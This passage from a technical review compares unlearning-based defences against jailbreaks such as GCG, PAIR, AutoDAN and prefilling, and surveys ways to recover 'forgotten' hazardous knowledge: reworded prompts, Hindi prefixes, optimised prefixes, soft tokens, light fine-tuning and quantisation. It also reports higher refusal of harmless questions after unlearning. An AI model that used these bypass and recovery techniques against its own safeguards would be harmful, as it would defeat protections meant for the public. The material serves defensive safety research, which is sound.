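- GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for a string of text to add to the request;
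- AutoDAN and PAIR, which rewrite the prompt again and again in response to how the model reacts;
- prefilling, which forces the reply to begin with a phrase that agrees to help.

A classifier with a reported accuracy of about 94.5% labelled each reply as harmful or harmless. The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 unseen requests. It also gives the perplexity of harmful answers to those requests, and the share of questions the model refused on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous.

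| Training | Plain | Templates | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | Perplexity | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25 | 67.8 | 91 | 73 | 80 | 87 | 1.71 | 4.0 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 17 | 54.3 | 78 | 68 | 69 | 88 | 1.74 | 4.4 |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 0 | 24.1 | 42 | 34 | 48 | 12 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| DPO, small $\beta$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 855,000 | 35.6 |
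| RMU | 0 | 0.5 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 33,700 | 11.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 0 | 3.9 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1,760,000 | 5.2 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 589,000 | 29.6 |

Safe Unlearning cut GCG's success rate from 73% to 4% and prefilling's from 87% to 0%. PAIR was the most successful attack against it, at 15%. General ability hardly changed. The score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, went from 6.74 to 6.78 out of 10, and MMLU went from 67.8% to 67.4%.

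The result also holds on other models. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, Safe Unlearning reduced the success rate of GCG from 87% to 5% and that of PAIR from 73% to 26%. On Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, GCG succeeded 53% to 65% of the time with no defence and 1% to 5% of the time after Safe Unlearning. These models are all small by current standards, but the defence showed no sign of weakening as model size increased.

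The "no defence" model is Meta's released model after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on their 1,000 harmless dialogues to match the others. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so attacks may have succeeded more often against this model than they would against the released one. This doesn't affect comparisons between the defences, which used the same dialogues. Small differences mean little, however, because each automated attack used only 100 requests. A measured 4%, for example, is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 10%.

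### What the NPO term adds

Refusal fine-tuning uses the same 100 requests, refusals and dialogues as Safe Unlearning, and its loss lacks only the NPO term. Comparing the two rows therefore gives a fair estimate of NPO's contribution, which is nearly all of the improvement. Refusal fine-tuning lowered GCG's success rate by five percentage points and left prefilling's unchanged. It made Llama-3.1 slightly more vulnerable to two other automated attacks, GPTFuzzer and DRA, whose success rates rose from 39% to 48% and from 75% to 81%. With the NPO term, these rates fell to 1% and 7%.

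The prefilling result is the most informative, because ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and this attack skips them. After Safe Unlearning, the classifier counted none of the model's continuations of the 100 prefilled answers as harmful, so NPO must have lowered the probability of some tokens after the opening. However, the prefixes were short phrases that agreed to help, and an attacker could supply much more of the answer.

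If the refusal term is removed instead, the model answers harmful requests with meaningless repetition, such as "useruseruser". Zhang and colleagues don't report attack success rates for this version, so the exact resistance NPO gives on its own is unknown. The rates were probably low, because gibberish rarely counts as a harmful answer.

DPO with a small enough $\beta$ is also effectively an unlearning method, and it did just as well as NPO against every attack. DPO with a large $\beta$ left the harmful answers about as likely as before and did much worse. The weight on DPO's gradient explains the difference. In the earlier example, where the weight fell to 0.09 with $\beta=0.5$, it would still be 0.44 with $\beta=0.05$, so training would keep lowering the harmful answer's probability.

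Circuit breakers train the model so that its activations on harmful text point in a direction unrelated to the original one. They also matched Safe Unlearning's resistance to jailbreaks, and the model refused far fewer harmless questions. But when attacked, it more often produces nonsense, where Safe Unlearning produces a readable refusal. For someone who only wants to prevent harmful answers, circuit breakers look like the better choice on Llama-3.1.

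Zhang and colleagues conclude that a large rise in the perplexity of harmful answers is essential for a low attack success rate. This roughly separates the methods that worked from those that didn't, since every method that left perplexity near 2 did badly. Among the methods that worked, however, higher perplexity didn't always mean better resistance. RMU's perplexity was one-seventeenth of Safe Unlearning's, yet PAIR succeeded less often against RMU.

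### The ripple effect

Most surprisingly, jailbreaks succeeded about as often on requests in the training set as on unseen ones. On Llama-3.1, GCG succeeded 4% of the time on both, and PAIR succeeded 14% of the time on trained requests and 15% on unseen ones. Zhang and colleagues call this the ripple effect, in which lowering the probability of some harmful answers also lowers the probability of others that the model never trained on.

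Overlap in wording is part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues measured the probabilities of individual tokens in harmful answers to unseen requests, before and after unlearning. One answer advises using false identity documents, as did an answer in the training set, and the probability of a token in that advice fell from 0.153 to about 2 in 10 million. The probability of "Criminal", in a phrase the model had not seen in training, fell from 0.510 to 0.00004. Even the probability of "Here" at the start of an answer to an unseen harmful request fell from 0.230 to less than 1 in 50 billion. In an answer about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of the same word barely changed, from 0.934 to 0.928. NPO had therefore made the word unlikely in harmful contexts without making the model forget it, which requires the model to distinguish those contexts from others.

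Zhang and colleagues argue that the original model already represents harmful answers in a similar way. They used t-SNE, which places similar items near each other, to make a two-dimensional plot of the model's last-layer activations at the end of each question or answer. Wrapping the same harmful question in different jailbreak prompts moved it to different parts of the plot. This would explain why refusal fine-tuning fails, because the model learns to refuse one cluster of questions and the jailbreak moves the question out of it. Harmful answers grouped together whatever their subject, and apart from harmless ones. If they are all represented similarly, an update that makes a hundred of them unlikely should affect the rest.

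The t-SNE map suggests a cause for the ripple effect but doesn't establish it. The harmless answers were replies to harmless questions, so a difference in topic could separate the two groups even if the model had no general concept of harm. t-SNE can also make groups look more distinct than they are. Nobody intervened on the clusters to test whether the effect disappears without them.

The title's claim that unlearning spreads from theft to bomb-making also needs a stricter test than a random split. When 100 of the 200 requests are chosen at random for training, most kinds of harm will appear in both halves, so the model may have just trained on several requests similar to an unseen one about explosives.

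### One mechanism for many harms

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, separated the kinds of harm. They looked for the individual weights that a model needs to write harmful answers, set those weights to zero instead of using NPO, and checked what else changed.

For each weight $W_{ij}$ they computed

$$I(W_{ij})=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right]$$

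where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the prediction loss on a harmful answer. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I$, so a strongly negative score marks a weight that helps the model to produce the answer. They ranked the weights by this score, left out any that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and removed the rest of the top-ranked ones. The harmful answers came from a version of each target model whose refusals they had disabled, so this is another use for answers in the model's own words.

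Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion parameters, sharply reduced harmful answers. Removing the next-ranked weights, or random weights of similar size, didn't have the same effect. Harmful answers stayed rare even when Orgad and colleagues used prefilling and also removed the model's ability to refuse, though the model then often wrote incoherent text. Most general abilities survived. Instruction following declined the most, partly because the models had become too ready to refuse.

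To test whether different harms share these weights, researchers identified the weights for one kind of harm, such as malware, after excluding every example that also involved a second kind, such as privacy violations. They then tested the model on the second kind. Harmful answers fell substantially for almost every pair. The weights for malware and physical harm overlapped considerably in one of the Qwen models, while the weights for harmful answers barely overlapped with those for trivia questions.

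This is the best available support for the ripple effect, because it shows that interfering with one kind of harmful answer can damage another, even when the two share no examples. It also relates fairly directly to NPO, whose first update to each weight, before the optimiser rescales it, is proportional to the same gradient that appears in the score. NPO therefore probably changes many of the weights that Orgad and colleagues removed, though nobody has compared the two sets.

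But the shared weights can't be the whole explanation. Orgad and colleagues found them mainly in models with extensive safety training, and the separation grew stronger during that training. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had little such training, they found no separation after disabling refusal. Yet Zhang and colleagues saw a strong ripple effect in a version of the same model. Either the two versions differ in some relevant way, or the overlap in wording alone is enough to produce the effect.

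After the removal, the models in Orgad and colleagues' study could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. The same procedure couldn't remove factual knowledge without damaging other abilities. So in these models, readiness to write harmful answers seems to depend on a small, separable set of weights, while factual knowledge doesn't. A method whose effect spreads easily from one harm to another is more likely to be acting on that readiness.

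### Harms that escape

Zhang and colleagues found that PAIR's successful attacks on Safe Unlearning often involved open-ended requests, such as one for a post claiming that disabled people are a burden on the economy. Two sets of instructions for making the same device will share materials and steps, but two dishonest essays on the same subject may share no arguments, so training against one does little to prevent the other. Zhang and colleagues call this dispersed knowledge, though it is doubtful whether knowledge is the right word, since a model that can write a persuasive essay can write a dishonest one.

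The researchers looked for further gaps by attacking the unlearned Llama-3.1 with GCG, using 15 questions from each of the 16 risk categories in AIR-Bench 2024, which are taken from regulations and company policies. Many of the failures involved implicit harm, such as a prompt asking the model to sort people's profiles by nationality. These were common in the categories for discrimination, hate and harm to children. In other failures, whether the response was harmful depended on policy or the user's intent. Instructions for building a chemical sprayer may help a farmer or an attacker, and whether a dating script for young adults is acceptable depends on whose rules apply. These failures occurred in the categories for privacy, sexual content, violence and extremism, and misuse in operational settings.

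With only 15 questions in a category, one success changes the rate by almost seven percentage points, so the ranking of categories is uncertain. The pattern still makes sense, because the effect spreads to answers that resemble the training answers, and a biased but polite paragraph resembles ordinary text. In most of the examples that resist unlearning, the problem is also something other than a hazardous fact.

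### Other designs

*Refusing halfway through.* The dual-objective method of Zhao and colleagues combines NPO with training to refuse after part of a harmful answer has already appeared. Their weighted version also changes NPO itself, by comparing each token with the reference model separately:

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^h_t\mid x,\,y^h_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^h_t\mid x,\,y^h_{<t})}\right)$$

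This removes NPO's sensitivity to length. In the earlier example of a 200-token answer whose tokens have all become half as likely, ordinary NPO has almost stopped lowering their probability, but here each token still has a weight of 0.97. The drawback is that the loss keeps lowering the probability of every token for much longer, including the harmless ones, so the retain data matters more.

Zhao and colleagues tested their models with prefilling, adversarial suffixes and multi-turn conversations. They report large reductions in attack success, especially for prefilling and suffixes. Training on partial answers may not be necessary for this, since Safe Unlearning, which had no such training, already reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks to zero in its own tests. The extra training should matter more when an attacker supplies more of the answer, or when the model starts to comply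 and has to stop.

*Editing the layers behind a harmful word.* SafeLLM does without NPO. It has the model write a reply, then scores the reply for harm with a separate classifier and with the model's own judgement. If the score is too high, it finds the token that contributes most to the harm and the layers that do most to produce it. It then changes the weights of those layers in one step:

$$\Delta=E\,K^\top\big(KK^\top+\lambda K_cK_c^\top\big)^{-1}$$

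Here $K$ holds the activations that lead to the harmful token, $E$ is the desired change in the layer's output for those activations, and $K_c$ holds activations from harmless text. A larger $\lambda$ protects the harmless text more and suppresses the harmful token less.

Li and colleagues compared it with Safe Unlearning on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-J-6B. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded on two sets of harmful questions the models hadn't trained on, one from StrongREJECT and one from GPTFuzzer.

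| Model and questions | No defence | Eraser | Safe Unlearning | SafeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, StrongREJECT | 79.7 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Vicuna, GPTFuzzer | 72.0 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Llama-2, StrongREJECT | 84.1 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Llama-2, GPTFuzzer | 78.3 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-J, StrongREJECT | 90.0 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| GPT-J, GPTFuzzer | 76.2 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

In Li and colleagues' own results, Safe Unlearning did better than SafeLLM on one of the Llama-2 tests and tied with it on the other, although they claim the lowest rate for SafeLLM throughout. Most of the gaps are under a point. Their claim that the forgetting is irreversible has even less support, because they never tried to retrain the knowledge into the model. The useful finding is that a separate group got similar results with Safe Unlearning on other models and questions.

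*Forgetting everything else.* Exclusive Unlearning turns the problem round. Sasaki and colleagues argue that nobody can list every harmful answer, so they specify only what the model should keep, such as medicine, and make it forget the rest. They have the model generate varied text and train it to become maximally uncertain about that text. For text of length $T$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

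$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,u\big]-T\log V$$

where $u$ gives every token the same probability and KL measures how far the model is from it. Lowering the left side therefore drives the model towards random guessing, while ordinary training on medical data holds its medical ability in place. When the output for a prompt is close enough to random, the system returns a fixed refusal.

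The next table gives the success rates, in per cent, for one set of harmful questions placed inside 20 kinds of jailbreak prompt. Every model except the original was also trained on the medical data.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | OLMo-2-1B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.5 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 29.2 |
| Medical training only | 48.6 | 60.3 | 39.2 | 45.9 |
| DPO | 6.7 | 3.5 | 20.8 | 28.6 |
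| Gradient ascent on harmful answers | 21.0 | 25.5 | 22.5 | 42.1 |
| Eraser | 17.2 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 45.1 |
| Exclusive Unlearning | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The gradient ascent results fit poorly with the ripple effect. That method trained on 40,000 harmful examples, while Safe Unlearning used 100 requests. It reduced the success rate of plain harmful questions to zero, but jailbreaks still worked 21% to 42% of the time. Sasaki and colleagues mapped the activations of one such model and found that jailbreak prompts moved harmful questions towards the region for general text, which unlearning had not affected. So lowering the probability of harmful answers does not always protect against disguised questions. Sasaki and colleagues didn't test NPO, and their loss, data and models all differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, so it is unclear which difference matters. One candidate is the lack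 of a term in their loss that teaches refusals.

Exclusive Unlearning achieves near-perfect scores, but it damages other abilities too much for use in a general assistant. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.3% to 0.4%, and its MMLU score fell to about the level of guessing. Its medical answers stayed about as good as those of a model that had only the medical training, so a hospital might accept the trade-off. However, a short further round of ordinary fine-tuning brought back many of the harmful abilities, so unlearning had not eliminated them.

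### Harmless questions that the model stops answering

Safe Unlearning raised the number of harmless XSTest questions that Llama-3.1 refused from 10 to 74 out of 250 (4.0% to 29.6%). XSTest includes questions such as how to kill a computer process, which seem dangerous only because of one word.

Refusal fine-tuning on the same refusals gave only 4.4%, so the rise comes from adding the NPO term. NPO probably makes it harder for the model to begin a helpful answer whenever the question resembles a harmful one, and the refusal term then trains it to refuse instead. DPO with a small $\beta$ had the same problem, at 35.6%. On Mistral-7B, however, Safe Unlearning raised refusals only from 2.8% to 7.2%, with almost as much protection, so the loss alone doesn't determine the size of the increase. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding harmless questions that resemble harmful ones to the retain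 set should reduce these refusals considerably, as it did for circuit breakers, but they didn't try it.

XSTest mostly catches models that react to single words. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, test something harder, which is whether a model can lose the harmful uses of a concept and keep the good ones. Their benchmark has 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts, with cybersecurity and social engineering the most common. One text in each pair puts the concept to harmful use, and the other puts it to a constructive use in a similar format. They fine-tune a model on both, unlearn the harmful half, and measure

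$$\text{separation}=\text{helpfulness on benign questions}-\text{harmfulness on harmful questions}$$

with another language model as the judge. The subtraction matters because a model that produces gibberish for everything is perfectly harmless, and existing benchmarks can reward it for that.

The experiments tested four methods: gradient ascent with a retain loss, a method based on self-distillation, RMU, and SimNPO (the variant of NPO without a reference model). All four reduced the recitation of harmful text, but separation stayed well below that of a model trained only on the benign half. Performance depended more on the model and the concept than on the method.

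Gradient ascent can badly damage a model. The figures below, for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, measure the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers.

| Model | Harmful questions | Benign questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| After fine-tuning on both halves | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| After gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The unlearned model did far worse on benign questions than the original model, which had never been trained on the benchmark. It had lost the ability to answer them, as well as the answers it had just learned. This happened even though the retain set consisted of benign texts about the same concepts, so closely matched retain data doesn't guarantee selective forgetting. Kale and Harris didn't test the full Safe Unlearning loss, which might do better because it also trains the model to write something else in place of the harmful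 answer.

### Whether the model still has the facts

The perplexity of harmful answers to unseen requests rose from 1.71 to about 589,000 on Llama-3.1. That value is too high to interpret as extensive forgetting.

Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so guessing every token at random would give a perplexity of about 128,000. The unlearned model's perplexity on the harmful answers is several times higher. A model that had never learned about a dangerous subject would still predict "the", "of" and the second half of a common word, so its perplexity would be much lower. A perplexity this high suggests that the unlearned model assigns high probability to some other text at each step, most likely a refusal. In several of the replies that Zhang and colleagues print, it repeats its apology over and over. To predict a refusal in place of a harmful answer, the model has to recognise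 that the answer is harmful.

The same uncensored model wrote both the training answers and the test answers, so some of the rise in perplexity may come from that model's style, such as its stock openings, headings and numbered steps, rather than from the content. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure perplexity on answers by another writer, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. The probability of the word "Here" at the start of one harmful answer fell to about 1.7 in 100 billion. If half the tokens in an answer had that probability and the model predicted the other half perfectly, the perplexity would be about 245,000.

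Avoiding the style of the training data can't by itself explain the attack results, though. A jailbroken model writes in its own words, and the unlearned models seldom wrote anything harmful in any wording. Unlearning therefore made something more general than that style unlikely, but it is unclear whether this includes the harmful facts themselves.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 harmless questions that draw on the same knowledge as the harmful answers, such as how a cash machine works, what legal uses a VPN has, and how a city supplies its water. The unlearned Llama-3.1 gave detailed, useful answers to 97% of them, and the unlearned Mistral to 99%. They rightly present this as a good result on side effects, but it also suggests that many of the facts behind the harmful answers are still in the models. The models no longer combine these facts into harmful answers, at least when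 asked in the ways the researchers tried.

Li and colleagues give a similar example for SafeLLM. After unlearning, the model no longer named an anaesthetic drug as a poison, but it could still explain in detail how the drug paralyses muscles. This is the right behaviour when a doctor asks, but it does very little to keep the information from a poisoner.

These questions are fairly easy, and most of the answers are in any encyclopaedia. They don't show whether the model has kept the rarer details that make instructions work, such as quantities or the order of steps. Nor does MMLU, the general exam. The MMLU score fell by only 0.4 points on Llama-3.1, but virology and computer security make up less than 2% of the questions, so scores in both subjects could have dropped by about 20 points without a larger fall in the total. A WMDP score before and after Safe Unlearning would be much more informative,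 but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

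## Prompting an unlearned model and inspecting its internals

Jailbreaks mainly test whether a model will write a harmful answer. To test whether it still has the knowledge, a tester can reword the question, ask for the answer in a different form, or read the model's probabilities and internal activations, all without further training. If one of these methods recovers an answer that the test itself didn't supply, the model still had the knowledge.

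Failing to recover an answer proves much less, partly because some of the tools are weak. A common one is the linear probe, a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the right option in a multiple-choice question, from the model's activations. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes may find information in the activations but are too weak to detect information in the weights. If the weights contain a fact that the model doesn't use while it reads a question, a probe can't detect it.

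### Rewording the questions

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tried simple prompt changes on models unlearned with RMU and with LLMU, an early gradient-ascent method, but did not test NPO. Accuracy rose by up to 1,750%, which is possible only if the model started below about 5.5%. Guessing on a four-choice test would score about 25%, so the model must have been avoiding the right option or answering in a form that the scoring didn't recognise.

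Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* by testing eight unlearning methods, though again not NPO. They asked each model the WMDP biology questions in their original form, with five worked examples, as a conversation, as a poem, in another language, without technical terms, and after irrelevant text in English, Latin or Hindi.

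RMU scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, while Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) fine-tunes the model to write about the hazardous subject as if it had no expertise in it. Both methods lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the questions from 66.5% to about 30%. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers had the requested format, a single letter from A to D, and about 40% of those were right. Jang and colleagues counted each remaining answer as a guess with a 25% chance of being right, which gives an overall score of about 31%. The ELM model used the requested format 90% of the time but was right only about 30% of the time.

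The RMU result suggests that the model retains more knowledge than its score reflects. To check, Jang and colleagues compared output-based scoring, which uses the model's written answer, with logit-based scoring, which uses whichever of the four letters has the highest logit. Under logit-based scoring, a model that retains the knowledge but writes gibberish still gets credit. The two scores were highly correlated, so the wrong format was probably hiding little knowledge. The RMU model may instead have kept to the format on the questions that unlearning had affected least.

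Putting Hindi text before the question raised the ELM model's score to 57.3%, recovering about three-quarters of the accuracy it had lost. The text had nothing to do with biology, so the knowledge must have been in the weights. ELM models built on Mistral and Llama 3 also recovered some accuracy. It is unclear why Hindi worked so well, though Jang and colleagues suggest that unusual token patterns may disrupt the suppression.

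The Hindi text also made it easier for probes to extract the right answers from the ELM model's activations. Probing with only the original questions would therefore have underestimated how much knowledge the model retained. Probes found nothing useful in the RMU model.

No other method showed a comparable recovery. Changing the prompt made little difference to models trained with RMU, representation rerouting or PB&J, which kept most of their general ability. It also made little difference to models trained with TAR, RepNoise, gradient ascent plus a retain loss, or a version of RMU with adversarial training, but these models had lost general ability, which may partly explain why they answered badly however the question was put.

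RMU's removal of knowledge is less robust than Jang and colleagues claim. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning an RMU model on five examples from the retain set restored nearly all its lost accuracy. The prompts and probes had missed knowledge that a little fine-tuning could recover.

### When the test supplies the answer

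A tester can use a program to search for text that draws out the right answers, instead of rewording questions by hand. Enhanced GCG, a variant of the GCG attack, looks for a single 100-token prefix that works on many questions. In an earlier study, such prefixes raised an unlearned model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%.

Feng and colleagues object that a prefix this long could contain the answers. Choosing among four options takes two bits, so they estimate that encoding 55% of about 1,300 answers takes 1,430 bits. A hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. Reaching a score of 55% could take as little as about 380 bits, because guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right.

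This shows only that the answers would fit. The search used fewer than ten questions, and any answers it put into the prefix had to come from those questions or from the model. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, searched for a prefix on that model with seven questions, and gave the prefix to the ordinary version. The ordinary model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried over some of what the other model had memorised, or it may have helped the ordinary model to use knowledge it already had. A second prefix, from a search on the ordinary model, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

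Their stronger evidence comes from changing the form of the answer. With an Enhanced GCG prefix, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it only had to favour the letter of the correct answer, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. Someone seeking help with a pathogen would need the written answer.

Feng and colleagues did test NPO, on Zephyr-7B, with a measure that looks for the shortest added text that makes the model give the correct answer. The search succeeds if that text is short enough. The result depended on what counted as giving the answer:

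- When the right letter only had to beat the other three, NPO made success slightly less common than in the original model.
- When the letter had to be the most likely of all tokens, NPO made success much less common.
- When the model had to write out the answer, NPO tended to make success more common.

The last result probably reflects how easily added text can steer the model, since NPO is unlikely to have improved the model's knowledge of weapons.

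The problem is worse with soft prompts, where the tester doesn't have to use real words. A soft token is a list of thousands of numbers that replaces a word's internal representation, and the search can adjust every number freely. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted how many soft tokens it took to make a model produce a chosen answer about TOFU's invented authors. Llama-2-7B-Chat needed 2.95 on average after training on the authors, 3.11 after NPO had made it forget them, and 3.07 if it had never trained on them. A single soft token could also elicit 150 random characters, and ten could elicit over 400. The search evidently supplies the answer, so its success doesn't indicate that unlearning failed.

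A similar objection applies to probes. Researchers train probes on questions labelled with the correct answers, so a probe may learn facts, or habits of the question writers, that the model itself never learned.

The best control is to run the same search, or train the same probe, on a model that never had the facts, and count only the difference. This is easy when the facts are about invented authors. For hazardous biology it would take a model pretrained on filtered data, so testers usually have to use weaker controls. They can search on one group of questions and test on another, or train the probe on shuffled answers to measure how well it scores when there is nothing to find. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit how much information an attack may add and report results for several forms of answer. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the Hindi experiment, because nobody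 optimised the text and it contained no biology.

### Recovering the forgotten questions

Even a model that gives no forgotten answers can reveal what it was meant to forget. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover the questions in the forget set. The attacker sees only the model's written replies and has examples of questions that the model should still answer. Unlearned models refuse or say they don't know unusually often when asked about the forgotten subject, and an automated search uses this pattern to find the subject and then the questions.

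The tests covered NPO, DPO and LUNAR, which redirects activations towards those for questions the model can't answer. The search identified the forgotten person or pair of companies in every run with only one to find. For NPO, it recovered an average of 94.3% of the forgotten questions, with another language model judging whether the topics matched. Only 53.0% of the questions it proposed were in the forget set, because NPO had made the model give evasive answers to related questions too.

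On one benchmark, the NPO models' replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, which would be a complete success on a standard forgetting score, yet the search recovered 96.1% of the questions. A model retrained without the data would have no basis for singling out those questions, so the unlearned models must still distinguish them from others.

None of this recovers an answer, so it can't establish that the answers remain, though one result in the paper hints that they might. On TOFU, the NPO models rarely reproduced the forgotten answers, with a word overlap of 0.09, but they still gave those answers an average probability of 0.80. If this is the per-token average that TOFU normally uses, most of each answer remained very likely once the model was given its beginning.

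For harmful knowledge, the leak itself is often harmless because it reveals what people already know, for example that developers don't want their models to help with nerve agents. The leak would matter more if the forget set covered a specific danger that wasn't public.

### Units that learn to block an answer

To see how a model might hide knowledge, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked at individual units inside it. (They are a different group from the one behind CALIBURN.) Their units are single numbers in the activations of a layer. For a question $x$ with answer $y$, they measure the influence of unit $i$ at token position $k$ as

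$$A_{i,k}=h_{i,k}\cdot\frac{\partial P_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial h_{i,k}}$$

where $h_{i,k}$ is the unit's activation. A positive value means that the unit supports the answer, and a negative one means that it works against it. Unlearning can make the answer less likely by weakening the units that support it or by strengthening those that oppose it. To tell the two apart, the paper compares each unit's influence before and after:

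$$D_i^{+}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)}\Big(\max_k A_{i,k}^{\text{before}}-\max_k A_{i,k}^{\text{after}}\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of forgotten facts. $D_i^+$ measures how much support the unit has lost. $D_i^-$ is defined the same way, but with the minimum instead of the maximum, and measures how much opposition the unit has gained.

Yang and colleagues used several methods, including NPO, to make Llama-3.2-3B unlearn facts about celebrities. Across the methods, units' opposition to the correct answer generally grew more than their support for it fell. They call the opposing units "spurious unlearning neurons" because these units block the answer while the units that hold it stay largely intact. With gradient ascent and a retain loss, the blocking units appeared mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on.

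If the knowledge is only blocked, further training might unblock it. Yang and colleagues retrained each model on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest, or retrained it on 1,000 unrelated instructions. The table gives the percentage of forgotten questions that the models then answered correctly. All the models scored zero before retraining.

| Method | Llama, 10% | Llama, 30% | Llama, unrelated | Qwen, 10% | Qwen, 30% | Qwen, unrelated |
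|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 73.3 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 66.7 | 63.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 42.9 | 23.3 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 42.1 | 46.7 | 23.8 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 47.9 | 18.2 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 29.4 | 13.0 |

NPO did better than the other established methods in most columns. The test used only questions that the unlearned model had got wrong. Each has three options, so a model that knew nothing and guessed afresh after retraining would get about 33% right. Compared with that baseline rather than zero, the gradient ascent and RMU models clearly recovered knowledge, but the NPO model shows signs of it in only one of six columns.

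The last row is the proposed remedy, SSIUU. It adds a penalty to the unlearning loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\mathcal{L}+\lambda\sum_{i\in I^-}\sum_{(x,y)}\big\lVert A_i^{(t-1)}-A_i^{(t)}\big\rVert_2$$

where $I^-$ contains the units with a negative influence at training step $t$. The penalty keeps their influence from changing much between steps, so the cheapest way to make the answer unlikely is to weaken its support. Yang and colleagues added it to gradient ascent with a retain loss, and nobody has reported what it does to NPO. They also left NPO out of their comparison on TOFU because the model collapsed.

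A second measurement supports the idea of blocking, though only for gradient ascent with a retain loss. The logit lens turns activations from an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. Yang and colleagues used it to compare the right answer with a random wrong one. In some later layers, the right answer had the higher probability only about 20% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a model without the knowledge. The model must still have contained information about the right answer to rank it lower so consistently. With SSIUU, the figure was close to 50%.

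The evidence for blocking units is still indirect, because nobody switched them off to see whether the answers returned. The influence measure would work badly on the harmful answers in the jailbreak experiments. The derivative of a probability is the probability multiplied by the derivative of its logarithm, so when an answer's probability is almost zero, every unit's influence on it tends to be almost zero too. The loss of support then looks like erasure even if the weights have kept all the knowledge.

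### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantise a finished model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory and make the model cheaper to run. The common 4-bit format NF4 rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels. If unlearning changed a weight by less than the gap between levels, the new weight will usually round to the same level as the original. Rounding can therefore bring forgotten content back, and it is a good test of unlearning because it can't teach the model anything.

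Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, cite a 2025 finding that 4-bit rounding can restore up to 83% of what a model has forgotten, and try to explain it. Suppose that unlearning may raise the loss on the retain data by at most $\varepsilon$. If it spreads its changes over $|C|$ weights, they estimate that the change to each is at most about

$$|\Delta\theta_i|\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{|C|\,\bar F}}$$

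where $\bar F$ measures how sensitive the retain loss is to those weights. For all eight billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B, with $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\bar F=1$, the limit is $2.2\times10^{-6}$. The narrowest gap between levels is about 380 times as wide.

Rounding doesn't necessarily cancel the unlearning, because some weights already lie so near a boundary that a tiny change pushes them over. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, about 1 in 380 will cross, and each of those will move by a full step. The average change then stays about the same but falls on far fewer weights. This may be one reason why recovery is uneven in practice.

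The table shows accuracy on WMDP, in per cent, before and after rounding. MANSU is Sadhu and colleagues' own method.

| Method and subject | Llama-3.1-8B, full precision | Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit | Qwen-3-8B, full precision | Qwen-3-8B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
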